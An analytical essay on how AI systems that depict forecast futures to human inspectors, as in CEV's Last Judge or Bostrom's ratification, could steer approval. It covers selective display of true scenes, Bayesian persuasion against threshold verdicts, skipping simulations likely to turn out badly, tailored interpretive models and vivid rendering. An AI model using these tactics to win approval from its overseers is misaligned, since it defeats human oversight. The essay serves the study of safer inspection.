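# How AI-made depictions of possible futures can manipulate the people who inspect them

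## Who would be shown a possible future, and for what decision?

A depiction of a possible future is any text, image, video or simulation that shows a person what that future would be like. People make them for one another, as when an architect draws a house before it is built or a surgeon describes life after an operation. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, depictions matter because several proposals for controlling a very capable system depend on them. The system forecasts what a plan would lead to, people look at the forecast, and the plan goes ahead only if they approve. But a system good enough to make the forecast may also be good at making it attractive, so people might approve a future because of how it was shown to them rather than what it would be like to live in.

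The arrangement has two parties. The presenter is the system that chooses which futures to show and how to show them. The inspector is the person who looks and gives a verdict. Events run in this order:

1. A system predicts what would follow from one or more courses of action.
2. The presenter picks some of the predicted futures, and some parts of each, to show. This is selection.
3. The presenter turns what it has picked into something a person can take in, which means settling on a medium, a level of detail, an order and an emotional tone. This is rendering.
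4. The inspector looks and answers. The answer may be a ranking, a request for changes, or a bare yes or no.
5. Something happens because of the answer. The plan runs, or it doesn't.

Selection and rendering are easy to confuse. Suppose a couple want to rent a flat in a city they can't visit. A letting agent has twelve flats in their price range and selects three to send them, and also leaves out the bedroom that looks onto the loading bay. Rendering is how the agent then presents the three flats, by photographing them on a bright morning with a wide lens and putting the balcony first. The photographs may all be genuine. The couple can undo some of the rendering by asking for a floor plan, but a floor plan won't show them the other nine flats.

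The agent could have sent all twelve, but a presenter with a forecast for a whole society has far more material than any inspector could get through in a lifetime. Even an honest presenter has to leave out nearly all of it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described a case in which the fate of humanity might depend on one such verdict. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. If the diamond is actually in box B, giving him box A follows his request but doesn't help him. CEV applies the same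 idea to moral questions and to everyone alive, and it leaves the options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge.

He uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, Fred agrees as soon as someone tells him about box B. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At long distance, he finds the wish incomprehensible. An inspector is a present-day person, so a CEV that worked as intended could well produce results that the inspector can't yet recognise as good.

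Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably starting the AI, in case they had made a mistake in writing the extrapolation procedure. He doubted it, asking "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery was gone, but many would be horrified that federal law had imposed abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thought something in humanity's far future was guaranteed to horrify people now, precisely because things will get better.

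This is a strong argument against inferring that a future is bad because it horrifies the viewer. Looking can still be useful, since a viewer in 1800 would also recoil from the sight of a dead planet, and would be right to. But if good and bad futures both contain something horrifying, I think the inspector learns almost nothing from finding one horror and has to judge how much of the whole future is horrifying. For that, the inspector depends on what the presenter chooses to show. Yudkowsky's visitor from 1800 watches, among other things, *The Matrix* and scantily clad dancers on MTV. If the same visitor were shown a school full of children who will never catch smallpox, the verdict on the year 2000 might be reversed, even though neither programme contained anything false.

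The other possibility he raised was a Last Judge, a single person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the outcome and returns one bit of information, 1 or 0. The judge can stop the outcome but not steer it. This restriction fits his view that programmers who adjust a running CEV are taking over the world, whereas anyone may refuse to be part of a project. He considered neither peeking nor declining to peek trivial, and he left open whether a finished theory of safe AI would require a Last Judge.

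In Yudkowsky's example of the job, future humanity decides to let infants develop in whatever direction their minds happen to point, instead of growing into what we would call people. The Last Judge sees the bereft parents weeping, reads the philosophical justifications, and must decide whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this particular outcome, but he also didn't expect to get ten out of ten such predictions right. The scene and the argument concern the same fact but favor opposite decisions. A presenter could push the Judge toward a 0 by lingering on the parents, or toward a 1 by opening with the philosophy.

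Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site, is more cautious about CEV as a whole. It reserves CEV for developers who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and recommends building a more limited system first. It also illustrates the trade-off in peeking by imagining ancient Greeks as the programmers. If they peek, they will be tempted to override a future that contains no glorious deaths in combat, but if they don't, they may miss a flaw in their procedure that leads the AI to turn their world into paperclips. The suggested compromise is again to let one person inspect the future and answer with one bit. This volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about a rejected future.

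Arbital warns that the simulated future might contain things that directly hack the mind of whoever looks, a hazard the 2004 essay doesn't raise in its discussion of the peek. The one-bit rule doesn't protect against this. It stops the inspector from steering and the programmers from learning by limiting what the inspector can report, but it doesn't limit what the inspector sees.

Yudkowsky was also against letting the AI explain itself to a horrified viewer, such as the visitor from 1800 who is wrong about interracial marriage. He guessed that a CEV which argued with humanity, or even displayed its internal reasoning, would hurt us, because people should invent their own philosophies and not get into the habit of asking their extrapolated selves for answers. He was worried about dependence rather than deception, since if people did nothing except ask, there would eventually be nothing left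 to extrapolate. The Last Judge seems to be badly placed with or without an explanation. A Judge who sees only the outcome may reject a good future out of culture shock, while one who also gets the reasons is listening to something far more intelligent argue for the plan the Judge is supposed to be checking.

### Previews and ratification

Ten years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out versions that looked more practical. He distinguished an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of broad and possibly long-range aims. He suggested that a genie might offer a preview, showing the user the most important aspects of the likely outcome and asking for confirmation before it acts. Designers could give a sovereign the same feature.

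Bostrom called the larger version "ratification". Suppose a project has written a sovereign AI meant to implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Before running it, the project builds an oracle solely to answer questions about what the sovereign would do. The oracle makes its forecast and gives the operator tools for exploring it. Bostrom suggested that these could include pictures of the future, intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen individuals, and statistics on how many sentient beings will exist at different times, with their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being. The oracle could also point out aspects of the future that the operator hadn't thought to ask about.

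These tools leave the presenter very different amounts of freedom. If biographies really are drawn at random, the presenter can't choose whom to show but can still choose how to tell each life. Pointing out what the operator overlooked relies entirely on the presenter's judgement of what matters. It is probably also the most valuable of these tools, since operators who rely on their own questions will find only the kinds of failure they have already imagined.

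Bostrom thought ratification had an obvious benefit, since the project can scrap the code if the forecast shows a ruined world. He also saw drawbacks. Opposing factions might accept CEV as an arbiter while each expects the outcome to favour it, then stop accepting it once they can see the outcome in advance. Sponsors might lose their resolve when they see what sacrifices are morally required. People who can reject every draft they dislike may end up with a future that fits their present preconceptions and contains no surprises. On balance, he favoured using a preview if one is available, but allowing the reviewer only to veto the outcome, and only a few times, rather than edit its details.

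That seems right, since a faction's disappointment matters little compared with a ruined world. But every drawback he lists comes from reviewers seeing the future accurately and responding badly. He assumed in the example that the oracle had been built successfully. Elsewhere in the book, he warned that an untrustworthy oracle could use its answers to psychologically manipulate the people reading them. A preview with pictures and life stories would give it many ways to do so.

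A preview can also fail when nobody intends harm. *Superintelligence 15*, a discussion guide from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a genie that tries hard to be helpful but has misunderstood its user's values. The genie must summarise heavily because the future is large and a conversation is short. The user will notice a disastrous detail only if the genie points it out, and the genie will do that only if it already suspects that the user might mind. A preview therefore helps when the system knows that some feature could be objectionable but isn't sure. If the system is wrong about what people value and doesn't know it, its summary will leave out the disastrous detail.

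### What exists now

Parts of this arrangement exist today. Language models write scenarios on request, and other generative models turn a written description into video or a scene the user can move around in. Little or no forecasting goes into this output, so a convincing clip of a flooded street is not evidence that the street will flood.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full set-up. It presents a proof of concept in which a language model projects the social consequences of its own advice. Given a question and a draft answer, the model lists events that could plausibly follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a time horizon and a severity (low, medium or high). The procedure keeps the events that rank highest by likelihood and severity, and identifies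 the groups of people each one would affect. The model then describes each event from the point of view of such a group, including the group's probable concerns, and uses the projected events and these descriptions to revise its answer.

Sun and colleagues report an improvement of over 20% on a new set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, and an average win rate above 70% against strong alternative methods on existing safety benchmarks. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both wrote the answers and projected their consequences, the revised answers won 99% of comparisons on one benchmark. On another, they won between 50% and 55% and lost about 40%. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answer was better. The results support the claim that imagining consequences makes a model's advice more careful, but the comparisons don't test whether the projected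 events would really happen.

The design is more relevant here than the scores. It combines prediction, a selection rule that favours likely and severe outcomes, and a rendering in the voice of the people affected. Favouring severe outcomes tilts the selection towards bad news. The projections go back to the model rather than to a human inspector, but someone could show the same material to a minister deciding on a drug subsidy without changing any of the earlier steps.

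The rest is still hypothetical, because no system can reliably forecast the state of a civilisation decades after a decision, and no one knows how to compute an extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky warned readers that he was describing what he wanted, not how to do it. The Last Judge and Bostrom's ratifying sponsor are from thought experiments about machines far beyond present ones. But selecting and rendering futures doesn't require such machines. A presenter with mediocre forecasts can leave out half of them and film the other half beautifully, and if the minister approves the subsidy after watching, people will still have to live with that decision.

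## When does choosing which true futures to show become manipulation?

A presenter has to leave out most of a forecast and choose a format for the rest. If it is capable enough, it will also know how each choice will affect the inspector. One argument is that if an AI can reliably predict what a person will do after seeing each thing it might show, it can't avoid manipulating them, because it will have foreseen their reaction to whatever it shows. This would apply even if the AI showed only true things. If it expects the inspector to say no after reading a page of plain text and yes after seeing slides with the same content, then it decides the answer by choosing the format.

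The premise is fair, but the conclusion uses "manipulation" too broadly to be useful. The term would then cover both a presenter that picks slides to help the inspector understand and one that picks slides to get the inspector to say yes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, discusses an argument that starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It concerns nudges, which steer people's choices subtly and without coercion. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even if she gives both figures, one must come first. Some defenders of nudges infer that deliberately choosing a frame isn't manipulative, since some frame was unavoidable. The entry counters with the case of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid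 bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse the push.

The trouble with the first argument is that it treats every bump as a push. Foreseeing an effect is different from choosing something for the sake of that effect. A workable test is whether the presenter would have made the same choice if it had the opposite effect on the verdict. Jones fails this test, because he wouldn't have pushed his rival if the push would have got the rival to the interview early. A presenter that always uses plain text passes, however well it predicts the verdict. So does one that picks whichever format best helps inspectors answer factual questions about the plan.

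### The philosophers' accounts

Suppose a mayor must decide whether to move a coastal town inland. A presenter has simulated twelve households after the move. Five are thriving, but in the other seven, people have lost their work or lost touch with everyone they knew. The presenter shows the mayor three of the thriving households, and every scene is accurate.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. If that means bypassing deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the presenter hasn't manipulated the mayor, because she thinks about the scenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is too narrow, since it would also exclude guilt trips and gaslighting. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more plausible version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that people aren't aware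 of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the mayor's case if she doesn't know how the presenter picked the scenes. But it has trouble counting a teenager's nagging for a new phone as manipulation, since everyone can see what the teenager is doing and why.

Accounts of manipulation as trickery fit the town example better. In Robert Noggle's version, beliefs, desires, emotions and attention all have standards they can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention does if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. On this view, a presenter can trick the mayor using only true scenes, by drawing all of the mayor's attention to three households and leaving none for the other seven.

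Supporters of the trickery view disagree about whose standards count, which matters for AI systems. Suppose the presenter has wrongly concluded that lost friendships are unimportant, so it leaves those households out. If manipulation means inducing a state of mind that the influencer itself regards as faulty, the presenter has not manipulated the mayor, but under an objective standard it may have, even though the mayor sees the same three scenes.

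Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Choosing which futures to show puts little pressure on viewers by itself, but the way a future is depicted can pressure them. If a child in one of the simulated houses turns to the camera and thanks the mayor for her new bedroom, the mayor learns nothing about how many households will thrive, but saying no becomes more unpleasant.

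Many of these definitions were written with human manipulators in mind. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that raise sales or votes. It may well settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that a machine without human intentions cannot manipulate. Michael Klenk's account avoids both answers. He thinks manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. A presenter that aims only for approval fits this description, even if it has no wish to deceive.

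None of these accounts has won general agreement, and some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Anne Barnhill advises identifying the particular feature that prompts the accusation and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include, and the difficulties of measuring each.

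A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions to its reward through relevant facts about the world. If a path from decision to reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. For a presenter that earns reward when a plan goes ahead, the path runs from the scenes it shows to the mayor's beliefs, then to the verdict and the reward.

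Having an incentive doesn't guarantee that a system acts on it, so Carroll and colleagues also consider intent. They count a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about its moral status. Under one definition they review, by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. An AI that can predict people's reactions meets the foresight condition easily. The last condition separates the manipulative presenter from the harmless one, because a presenter that gets the same reward for a yes as for a no doesn't benefit from the yes and so doesn't intend it.

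Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. On their view, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. This division leaves no room for the nagging teenager. It also gives too much weight to a label on the film. A notice reading "we chose these scenes to win your approval" would remove much of the covertness but leave the mayor just as ignorant of the other households.

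Judging whether someone was harmed requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If every change in a person counted as harm, a news service would harm its readers by informing them. Some researchers have proposed classifying all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make a tutoring program manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even though its purpose is to change what pupils believe and pupils can consent to that. This objection is even stronger against the argument about perfect prediction, which doesn't require intention at all.

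True statements can manipulate people. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. Ordinary training may encourage models to manipulate in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what human raters score highly, so without further constraints the model probably has an incentive to win approval by any means available.

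### The informational benchmark

The plane crash example suggests a way to measure the problem without first defining "manipulation". Hearing about the crashes should raise the traveller's fear by some amount, which depends on why the speaker brought them up. We can call this justified change the informational benchmark, meaning the change in belief that is warranted by what a person sees, given how the presenter selected it. If the person's belief changes by more than that, the excess needs another explanation, such as the rendering or the person's failure to allow for the selection.

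Bayes's rule gives the benchmark when the numbers are available:

odds after = odds before × (chance the presenter shows this if the plan is good ÷ chance the presenter shows this if the plan is bad)

The chances refer to what the presenter shows, not to whether the scenes are true. Suppose each household has an 80% chance of thriving after a good move and a 40% chance after a bad one. The mayor starts out 30% confident that the move is good, or odds of 3 to 7. She then sees three thriving households.

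If the presenter drew the three at random, a good plan would produce this result 51% of the time (0.8 cubed) and a bad plan 6% of the time (0.4 cubed). The evidence is eight times as likely under the good plan, so the odds become 24 to 7, and the mayor should be 77% confident.

Now suppose the presenter looked through all twelve households and picked the three doing best. At least three of the twelve would almost certainly be thriving under a good plan, but the same would be true about 92% of the time under a bad one. The scenes hardly distinguish the two plans, so the mayor's confidence should rise only to about 32%.

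The pictures are the same whether the sample is hand-picked or random. Even if nothing in them is false and no music has been added, a mayor who mistakes a hand-picked sample for a random one shifts her estimate by 47 percentage points when she should shift it by 2.

Rendering can be tested in a similar way. A 90% survival rate and a 10% fatality rate are the same fact, so patients should end up with the same belief whichever one they are told, unless the surgeon's choice of words hints at what she recommends. Any remaining difference is an effect of the frame. The benchmark also allows for under-reaction. Someone who reads that a flood will destroy forty thousand homes may react too little, and a film of the flood may then strengthen their reaction a lot without making it excessive. People who accept the argument from prediction would call this manipulation too, since the presenter would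 be using a format to bring someone's feelings into line with the evidence, but by the benchmark it is a correction. Experiments are needed to find out how much vividness changes people's judgement, but a presenter that claims to be correcting an under-reaction is asking people to trust its own estimate of how strongly they should react.

The benchmark also can't measure some things, most importantly changes in the inspector's values. After an evening of scenes from inland farms, the mayor might have an accurate idea of how many households will thrive and no longer care about the sea. Bayes's rule can't assess that change, because it concerns beliefs about facts and takes her preferences as given. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to compare such shifts with "natural shifts", the changes people would have undergone without the system. But people can drift into extreme views without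 AI, and it isn't obvious why that drift should be the standard.

The benchmark also places few limits on which options reach the inspector. The political scientist William Riker used "heresthetic" for manipulation that works by "structuring the world so you can win", as when politicians redraw a district's boundaries. A presenter that wanted the mayor to approve a particular plan could make sure that the two alternatives were dreadful, then give her balanced depictions of all three. She would form justified beliefs about each plan and approve the one the presenter wanted.

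### Forcing a presenter to show everything

The mayor's mistake was to ignore how the presenter chose which futures to show. An inspector who considers the presenter's motives can sometimes do much better. Economists have studied how much better in models called disclosure games.

Suppose a presenter has a single score for a plan, from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely beforehand. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't lie, and the inspector knows that it has the score. If inspectors took silence to mean an average plan, they would value it at 5.5, so every presenter with a 6 or more would publish. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, worth 3 on average, so presenters with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a presenter with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets the inspector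 learn the score without having any power to demand it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom called extreme scepticism. The salesman's best strategy is then to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

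This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a future, but it rests on a strong assumption. Milgrom noted that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Otherwise the salesman can hide a bad test result by never mentioning the test.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses listeners who are unsure both what is true and what the speaker knows. Uncertainty about what the speaker knows stops the unravelling. On the ten-point scale, suppose half of all presenters never worked out a score, and the inspector can't tell which ones. A presenter may now be silent because it has no score to publish. By the same reasoning as before, presenters with a score of 5 or more publish, those with a score from 1 to 4 stay silent, and the inspector should value a silent presenter's plan at about 4.6. The inspector therefore overvalues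 a plan that scores 1, and values the plan of a presenter that honestly has no score at 4.6 instead of 5.5.

Inspectors of AI forecasts will usually be in this position. They won't know which futures the system has simulated, how far ahead it looked, or whether it stopped a simulation that was going badly. A system with an incentive to please might avoid running a simulation likely to produce an unwelcome result, so that it could truthfully report having no result.

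Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items that will fit, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. The buyer isn't fooled but, however sceptical, can't work out whether the hidden items are slightly worse or catastrophic. Someone inspecting a forecast of a whole society has the same problem, because the forecast leaves out nearly everything.

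### Persuading an inspector who knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an inspector who knows exactly how the presenter selects its views is not necessarily safe. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation and a judge who knows both the design and what the prosecutor wants. The numbers in the example apply equally well to a plan.

A plan is good with probability 0.3. The inspector approves if she is at least 50% confident that it is good, which is the right threshold if mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections are equally bad. The presenter wants approval whether or not the plan is good. Before anyone examines the plan, the presenter commits to showing a favourable view of every good plan and of 3/7 of the bad ones, and an unfavourable view of the rest. The inspector knows this rule.

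Suppose that out of 100 plans, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The presenter shows favourable views of all 30 good plans and of 30 bad ones. When the inspector sees a favourable view, she correctly concludes that the plan has a 50% chance of being good, and approves it. She approves 60 plans, half of them bad.

| What the inspector does | Approved, out of 100 | Mistaken approvals | Correct verdicts |
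|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at nothing and rejects every plan | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Sees the full truth about each plan | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Sees selected views and allows for the rule | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Takes every favourable view as proof, and the presenter exploits it | 100 | 70 | 30 |

With equal stakes, the careful inspector in the third row does no better than if she hadn't inspected the futures at all, though the inspection helps the presenter. The inspector in the last row ignores the selection, so the presenter can show her a favourable view of every plan, and she does far worse than if she hadn't looked. Allowing for the selection rule protects an inspector from this loss but doesn't make the inspection useful to her.

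Bayes's rule requires only that the inspector's beliefs average out to what she believed before. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 30%. The presenter can distribute her beliefs in any way that keeps this average, and it does best by bringing as many cases as possible exactly up to the 50% threshold. It gains nothing from confidence above 50%, since she approves at 50% anyway, or from any confidence in the cases she rejects.

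Selective display can benefit the presenter because the inspector's yes-or-no verdict depends on whether her confidence passes a threshold. If she instead reported her confidence as a score, and the presenter's reward rose in proportion to that score, selective display would gain the presenter nothing, because her average score would be 30% whatever it showed. Yudkowsky allowed his Last Judge only a single bit, which creates the same kind of threshold.

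Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect. If the inspector insists on 90% confidence, the presenter can show favourable views of only one bad plan in 21. Approvals fall to a third of all plans, and only one approval in ten is a mistake. But the sensible reason to insist on 90% is that a mistaken approval is nine times as bad as a mistaken rejection. With mistakes weighted that way, the inspector again gains nothing over rejecting every plan unseen.

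A related result would make this hard to notice in practice. When the inspector takes the action the presenter likes least, she is certain to be right. All 40 plans she rejects are bad, so someone who audited only the rejections would find no mistakes.

It is hard to say whether any of this is manipulation. The inspector has no false beliefs, and the presenter doesn't hide its motive or method, so its influence is neither covert nor trickery in the usual sense. Her beliefs change by exactly the amount the informational benchmark prescribes. Yet the presenter has doubled the approval rate by arranging what she will and won't find out. This looks like Riker's sort of manipulation, since the presenter designs her situation and lets her reason correctly within it. An inspection can therefore pass the benchmark and still be worthless.

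The model assumes that the presenter can't conceal or distort a result once it has one. The law requires the prosecutor to report his full findings. An AI system fits this assumption better than a prosecutor in one respect, because training largely fixes how it selects scenes before it is given a particular plan, and its developers could measure that tendency and publish it. But a developer might change how the system selects scenes for a plan the developer cared about.

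*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* treats the case in between. In its example, a central bank usually follows its official reporting rule but sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm that reads the report can't tell which has happened. Suppose, in the example of the plans, that someone overrides the rule in one case in five and shows a favourable view regardless of whether the plan is good. Under the old rule, a favourable view would then justify only 44% confidence that the plan is good, and the inspector would stop approving any plans. The presenter can regain her approval by tightening the official rule so that it gives a favourable view of 2/7 of bad plans instead of 3/7. If overrides happen in more than three cases in seven, no official rule is strict enough to persuade her, and she rejects even the good plans.

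### Supplying the interpretation as well as the facts

So far, the inspector has known how to interpret what she sees. If a forecast shows an unfamiliar society, she may need someone to explain what the scenes mean, most obviously the presenter.

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuasion that works through interpretation alone. Everyone has the same data, and nobody hides or invents any of it. The persuader offers a model, which is an account of how the data bear on the question, and the listener adopts whichever available model makes the data look most likely.

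In their example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose last three succeeded. In fact, every startup has the same unknown probability of success. An investor who starts with no idea what that probability is and counts all five startups should put the chance of another success at 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which would make the chance 80%.

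The false account also fits the record better. Under the true account, in which one probability governs every result, this exact sequence had a 1.7% chance, compared with 8.3% under the entrepreneur's account. An investor who picks the better fit will choose the wrong account, because a story tailored to the data after the event can seem to explain results that were due to chance.

The mayor could meet the same problem even if she insists on seeing all twelve households and the presenter shows them. Suppose it then says that most of the unhappy families moved in the first year, before the new bus line opened. That may be true, but the suggestion that only the later families count may still be wrong. Scepticism about missing evidence would not help her here, because she has seen all of it.

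This kind of persuasion is limited because a model that fits the data very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can persuade you that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. Making a free throw is common, and players like James are extremely rare. A persuader can change beliefs most when the data are noisy or when the listener's own explanation fits the data badly. More data can help a persuader, because a longer record has more points at which they can claim that things changed.

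Their results depend on listeners who can judge an explanation but don't think up rival ones or account for the persuader having seen the data before choosing the story. An experienced inspector might do both. The main results still hold qualitatively when listeners are warier of biased persuaders. Competition between persuaders may not solve the problem either, because the explanation that fits best wins. Persuaders therefore overfit, and listeners tend to keep roughly their original beliefs even when the evidence should have changed them. An inspector listening to two rival AI systems might learn less than she could have from the facts.

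The informational benchmark also becomes harder to determine. In the startup example it is 57%, because the truth is given as part of the example. Nobody can stipulate what a town will be like in fifty years, and the disagreement may be about which model is right.

### Measuring it in language models

Researchers have begun to measure related behaviour in conversations with language models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. It builds on Shen and colleagues' finding that agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. It adapts their manipulative model and also measures belief shift, to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can counter the effect.

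Experimenters can reasonably record how much a user's beliefs shift, but honest advice shifts beliefs too. If a user becomes 20 points more confident in a plan, the figure alone doesn't show whether the facts justified 20 points, 5 or none. To find out, an experimenter would need to know every fact the model had available and how it tends to choose among them. A cleaner test of selective disclosure would give a model a fixed set of true findings about a plan, forbid it to invent anything, and reward it for approval. Unlike a human prosecutor, the model could be tested thousands of times, on different plans, to show what it leaves out and when. The experimenter could then use that record to calculate how far a reader's belief should move.

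## How much does vividness change what people think of a future?

Asking someone to picture an outcome gives them no new facts about it, so by the informational benchmark their estimate of its probability should not change. Any change comes from vividness, meaning how concrete, sensory and emotionally engaging the outcome has become for them. Psychologists have run this test since the 1970s and have usually found that the estimate changes.

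### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than students who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect didn't appear in their predictions of the team's record. Perhaps imagining a season affects those predictions less because fans can estimate a record by going through the fixtures.

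Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll attributed the result to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments of this kind and proposes another mechanism. To picture an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. While it lasts, this assumption changes how they set up the problem, how they weigh evidence and what further information they look for, and rival outcomes come to seem less likely. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Watching a depiction of a future is probably such a task, since it is hard to follow a film about a town in 2060 while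 keeping in mind that the town may never exist.

Choosing which future to depict may influence people before anything is rendered. Hirt and Markman (1995) noted in *Multiple Explanation* that people think an outcome is more likely when they are merely asked to think about it. They also found that this bias shrank when people had to explain a plausible alternative as well.

In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) tested whether imagining a scenario changes what people do. In some experiments, people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and afterwards believed more strongly that it could happen to them. In the best-known experiment, an experimenter stood on people's doorsteps and told some of them about the benefits of cable television, but asked others to imagine enjoying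 those benefits. On a questionnaire that followed, those who had imagined the benefits wanted cable more than those who had only been told about them (an average rating of 5.26, against 3.83) and thought they were more likely to subscribe (4.53, against 3.37).

The company's offer reached the householders two to six weeks later. Of those who had imagined having cable, 65.8% accepted a free week and 47.4% subscribed, compared with 41.5% and 19.5% of those who had only heard about it.

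That is a large effect for a few minutes of imagining, but the groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 38 and 41 households, with 18 and 8 subscribers respectively, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 8 and 48 percentage points. The two groups were about equally likely to send back a postcard asking for details, and they made similar predictions of how popular cable would become. Imagining having cable made the householders want it more without changing their forecast for other people, so someone who checked an inspector only for inaccurate forecasts would miss this kind of effect.

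Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that most people have had, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the illness, those who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

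In *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, Petrova and Cialdini (2005) found the same reversal for preferences. Across three studies, appeals to imagine using a product made people like it less when they were poor at forming mental images or when the advertisement hadn't presented it vividly. People seem to judge something less favorably when they find it hard to picture.

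A presenter can therefore sway an inspector in two ways. It can depict the plan it favours so vividly that the inspector hardly has to imagine anything, and it can leave the inspector to picture the alternative from a paragraph of abstractions. A plain description isn't neutral either, because a future organised around institutions that nobody has seen may well be judged worse for being hard to picture, whatever its merits.

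Vividness can also help people take in facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a study that Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues published in 2021. They had participants imagine a scenario involving COVID-19 and estimate the risk of infection where they lived, then showed them the actual figure. People changed their minds more when the figure surprised them, and imagining the scenario first strengthened that response. The direction of the change depended on the actual figure, and the changes were still there one to three weeks later.

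### Detail and the conjunction error

A depiction has to be specific. A forecaster can say that a town will probably prosper, but a film must give the town a harbour, a main employer and weather. Each detail could be wrong, so adding details can only lower the probability that the whole depiction is accurate. Yet Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge a scenario to be more probable when details are added.

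The rule at stake is the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every case in which both happen is already a case in which B happens. The rule holds whether or not one event causes the other.

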